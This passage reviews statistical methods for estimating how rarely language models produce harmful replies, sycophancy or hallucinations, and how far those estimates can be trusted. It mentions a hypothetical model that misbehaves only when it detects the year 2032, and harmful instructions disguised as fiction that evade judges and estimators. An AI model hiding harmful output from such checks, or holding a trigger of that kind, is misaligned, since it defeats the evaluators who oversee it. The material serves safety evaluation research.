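Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the same rates from 1,000 replies per request. The replies came from an altered copy of each model that refuses less often but is otherwise close to the original. Most of the estimates agreed with the counts, and they estimated that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4. They found a similar reduction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 prompts for each, and the reduction was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

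With 10,000 samples per request, the smallest nonzero reference value is 10^-4, which corresponds to one harmful reply. The 95% confidence interval for that value runs from about 2.5×10^-6 to 5.6×10^-4, so an estimate that agrees with it is only weak evidence that the estimator is accurate. The comparison also leaves out every request with no harmful replies, which is 82% of requests for Olmo. Those requests could at least have been used to detect overestimates. If a request produced no harmful replies in 10,000 samples, an estimate of 1% would be plainly wrong.

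The same paper also lists estimates too small to check by counting harmful replies. For one request to Phi-4, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate is 5.0×10^-12. The estimate for a paraphrase of the same request is 1.5×10^-3, about 300 million times higher. Part of that gap may be real, since Angell and colleagues drew ordinary samples for the paraphrases with the highest estimates and got harmful replies at about the predicted rates. They could not check the low estimate this way, because seeing one harmful reply at that rate would take about 200 billion samples on average. It may also be too low, because importance sampling returns very low figures when the altered copy rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the original would.

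In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues used a much smaller model, TinyStories-8M, which has about eight million parameters and writes children's stories. They asked how often it produces text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read, and how often it produces text with an extremely high or low probability. Their sampler moves from one complete story to the next by cutting the story at some point and having the model write a new ending. It generates several sequences of stories this way, each biased towards the rare event by a different amount, and combines them.

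They compare their estimates only with direct sampling, and the millions of stories they could generate are enough to confirm probabilities down to about 10^-6 at best. Smaller estimates depend on the walks having found all the important kinds of story. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* later reported a test suggesting that the walks may miss some. Yang, Mittal and colleagues ran the sampler on events with known probabilities and gave it 38% more computation than their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sampler's local changes, which make it hard to reach an isolated group of outputs.

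*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the variance of the estimates from Dorman and colleagues' sampler by a median of 12% without generating any more text. It used the probabilities of the tokens that the model could have chosen at each step as well as the one it did choose. The reduction was equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations, but the estimates would still miss any kind of story that the walks never reached.

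### Splitting the model's own replies

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a form of splitting to half-written replies, all sampled from the original model rather than an altered copy. Suppose the method starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first checkpoint, 96 look harmless and four look as though they might lead to the rare event. The method randomly copies and discards replies until the harmless and promising groups have 50 each, then divides each group's total weight equally among its replies. Each harmless reply now has a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192, and each promising one 0.04/50 = 0.0008. If five of the promising replies end in the event and none of the harmless ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.4%.

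The method judges how promising a reply is from the model's internal activations or from a score for the text so far. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the replies, so a poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average. Researchers can also reuse the same replies if they change the definition of the event, whereas an altered copy of the model made for the old definition may fail on the new one.

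Splitting is reportedly more efficient and reliable than naive sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models. It should work best when a failure develops gradually. If the failure depends on one token that the model produces once in a billion times, there are no promising partial replies to copy, and splitting is barely more efficient than naive sampling.

### References from next-token probabilities

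Yang and colleagues found a way to get precise reference values without counting hits. Their main event is that a chosen token v appears somewhere in the first L tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time". For each ordinary reply, they add up the probability that the model gave to v at every position, stopping if v appears:

Σ p(v | tokens before position ℓ) · 1[v has not yet appeared], for ℓ from 1 to L.

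Each term is the chance that v first appears at that position. Since v can first appear only once, the sum averaged over many replies is exactly the probability that v appears at all. If the model gives "tree" a probability of 10^-10 at each of ten positions, a single reply contributes 10^-9, even though "tree" does not appear in it. The same replies provide reference values for every other token in the vocabulary.

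For the rarest events, the standard error of the reference value was 0.74% on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and 1.32% on Google's Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

Their estimator counts only actual appearances of the token instead of using this shortcut. It trains an altered copy of the model to produce the token more often while staying close to the original, then uses importance sampling. Their target was for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The table shows the average number of replies needed to meet this target for tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, not counting the 38,400 used to train each altered copy.

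| Model and length | Altered copy | Naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

Counting the computation used for training, the median saving was about 5,700-fold for events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. The accuracy target is fairly loose, since naive sampling meets it once it has a 95% chance of at least one hit, but the savings remained large for tighter targets.

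The Gemma-2 results are unusually well verified for a model of more than a billion parameters, though the events tested were well suited to the method. When the event is the appearance of a single token, training has a very clear goal, because the model's probability for that token measures progress at every step. The savings were smaller for events that required three words. At probabilities of around 5×10^-6, the altered copy needed about 1,000 times fewer samples than naive sampling when the words had to appear in a set order, and about 200 times fewer when any order would do. With training included, these savings fell to 8 and 11 times, respectively. For common events, training took far more computation than it saved.

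They also tried an event closer to a judgement about content, in which a simple classifier rates the text as profane. On Gemma-2, at the strictest threshold shown, the altered copy needed 384 replies and naive sampling needed about 47,000, roughly 120 times as many, again not counting training. The event had a probability of about 6×10^-5. The classifier only adds up a score for each word, so this is still far from recognising a harmful plan.

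### Forecasts checked on held-out queries

Another kind of check hides part of the data and tries to predict it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how high the worst Q(c) is likely to be when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q_n be the level that one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

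−ln Q_n = C · n^(−β),

and fit C and β to the ten highest values in a small test set. For example, suppose that the worst query in ten has a probability of 10^-8 and the worst in a hundred has 10^-6. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, a drop of a quarter, and the formula predicts another drop of a quarter for every further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Predicted worst Q(c) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-8 |
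| 100 | 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 3×10^-5 |
| 10,000 | 4×10^-4 |
| 100,000 | 3×10^-3 |

To test this, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they computed the probability that a Claude model would reply with one particular sentence of harmful instructions. A single forward pass gives this probability exactly, so the reference values have no sampling noise. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

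The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 250. It gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. If the main method's average error and its share within a factor of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000 times. This minimum assumes that every forecast within a factor of ten was off by the full factor.

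A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so one fixed sentence represents it poorly. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looking for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the smallest nonzero rate they could measure with 500 replies was 1 in 500, so this more realistic test covered only fairly common behaviour.

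The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may adapt their queries to the model, but they didn't study such shifts. The method also assumes that the highest values in the small set are enough to predict the rest of the tail. A model that misbehaves only when it detects the year 2032 could have a tiny probability of misbehaving on every test query, and ten points from that set would not reveal the jump in probability when it detects that year. The check also doesn't reach deployment scale. The longest forecast tested covered just under three orders of magnitude, and going from 90,000 queries to a billion adds another four, though Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation.

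Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was easier because the 25 paraphrases of each request were divided at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had a paraphrase in the first. Both groups' probabilities came from the same estimator, so the test would not have revealed an error common to all the estimates.

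### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

In their May 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also start from an altered model that rarely refuses, but they blend its logits with those of the original, Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions instead of reweighting its replies. For blends that comply with a harmful request often enough to measure, they plot the logarithm of the compliance rate against the original model's share of the blend. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to a 100% share to estimate the original model's rate.

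To get reference values, they drew 100,000 replies to each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. They kept the requests with no compliant reply in 100 attempts and split them by whether any of the 100,000 replies complied. They scored each method by the chance that it would give a random request with a compliant reply a higher estimate than a random request without one. Extrapolation matched naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

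This score measures only ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. Requests near the boundary can also be put in the wrong group, since one with a true probability of 3×10^-6 has a 26% chance of producing a hit in 100,000 replies. The importance sampling in this comparison drew its replies directly from the altered model, while Angell and colleagues first tuned theirs to stay close to the original, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation beats the tuned version.

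Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold in other settings. A small error in its slope can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the blends comply 30% of the time when they are 50% original model and 3% of the time when they are 60%. A line through these two points gives 3×10^-6 for the original model. If the second rate were really 6%, the estimate would be about 10^-4, and if it were 1.5%, about 10^-7. A twofold error in one measurement therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 32. Their procedure fits more points than this, which reduces the noise, but more points don't help if the true curve bends beyond the last one. It would bend if the original model could also fail in a way unrelated to refusal. The line might then predict 10^-9 when the true rate levels off at 10^-5.

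### The rarest reference values

The table compares the reference values in four of the studies that tested models with more than a billion parameters or, for Claude, models of unpublished size.

| Study | Model | Event | Smallest nonzero reference | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and four others | Harmful reply | 10^-4 | 10,000 replies |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Compliance with a harmful request | 10^-5 | 100,000 replies |
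| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Keyword in the reply | 2×10^-3 | Up to 500 replies |
| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters | Chosen token within ten tokens | Between 10^-9 and 10^-7 | Next-token probabilities |

For events that can happen in many different ways, the Gemma-2 probabilities are the smallest in the table. They are about as small as those of the rarest targets in the 2024 benchmark, but the event they measure is the appearance of a harmless token. For behaviour that a judge considers harmful, the smallest value is 10^-5, or one hit in 100,000 replies. A single fixed sentence is an exception, because anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate its probability exactly, however small it is.

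### When no reference exists

Without a reference value, a developer can only look for signs that an estimate is wrong, and ordinary sampling still provides some. If the estimate is 10^-3 and 10,000 replies contain no hit, the estimate is almost certainly too high, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 22,000 if the estimate were correct. One genuine hit in 10,000 replies would discredit an estimate of 5×10^-12.

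Other checks test the estimator itself, but they can mislead. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions openly with probability 10^-7 and disguised as fiction with probability 9×10^-7, so the true total is 10^-6. An altered copy gives them openly half the time but disguises them as fiction only once in a million replies. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy will usually contain about 500 open answers and no fiction, so the estimate will be 10^-7, a tenth of the true total.

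**Spread of the importance weights.** A few very large weights make an estimate unreliable, so researchers often summarise the spread as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². This equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same and approaches one when a single weight dominates. In the example, every open answer could have the same weight, 2×10^-7, so the effective sample size of the hits would equal the number of hits. The average weight over all 1,000 replies would also be correct, at about one, because the 500 harmless replies have a weight of about 2 each. Neither check would reveal the replies missing from the sample. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to guide training, but they stress that the observed weights can't show whether the sample has missed some outputs. When they let their altered copies differ too much from the original, the copies produced the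 event in only a few ways and the estimates were much too low.

**Repeated runs.** A hundred runs of 1,000 replies each would probably agree to within a few percent, all near 10^-7. There is only about a 10% chance that any of the hundred runs would include a dangerous piece of fiction. If one did, that reply would have a weight of 0.9 and raise the run's estimate to about 9×10^-4. A researcher might well discard this run as an outlier, even though it is the only one that detected the larger part of the risk. Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs on the small transformers were consistently wrong in the same way.

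The way researchers summarise the runs can also hide the problem. Yang and colleagues describe a very rare token for which their estimates were mostly too low and the worst of any shown. That token still had the greatest improvement in average squared error over naive sampling, because an underestimate adds little to the squared error. They therefore report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of the runs stay within, although this measure still needs a reference value.

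Agreement between methods that make different assumptions is better evidence than agreement between runs of the same method, because the methods are less likely to make the same mistake. But they may still share weaknesses. Importance sampling and Pernice and Aranguri's extrapolation can both start from a model altered to refuse less, and in the example both might sample mainly open answers. Weighted Ensemble sampling doesn't use an altered model, but if its signal for promising replies responds only to open instructions, a typical run will also miss instructions hidden in a story. All three methods also rely on a judge. If the judge doesn't recognise hidden instructions, all three will give an estimate of 10^-7 even if their samples contain many of them.

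Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the methods must be wrong, but it doesn't show which one. On the small transformers, QLD and GA-AMLS often disagreed by orders of magnitude.

Researchers can also train a model to fail at a rate they know. For a fixed prompt, they could train it to include an unusual code word in about one reply in a billion, then measure the exact rate from the next-token probabilities. An estimator that can't find the code word fails the test, but passing shows only that it can handle a code word, which is a single token with an obvious signal to follow. A real failure may take hundreds of tokens, have many forms and leave no such signal. Having more forms can matter a lot. For the three-word events on GPT-2, just allowing the words in any order cut the saving in samples to about a fifth.
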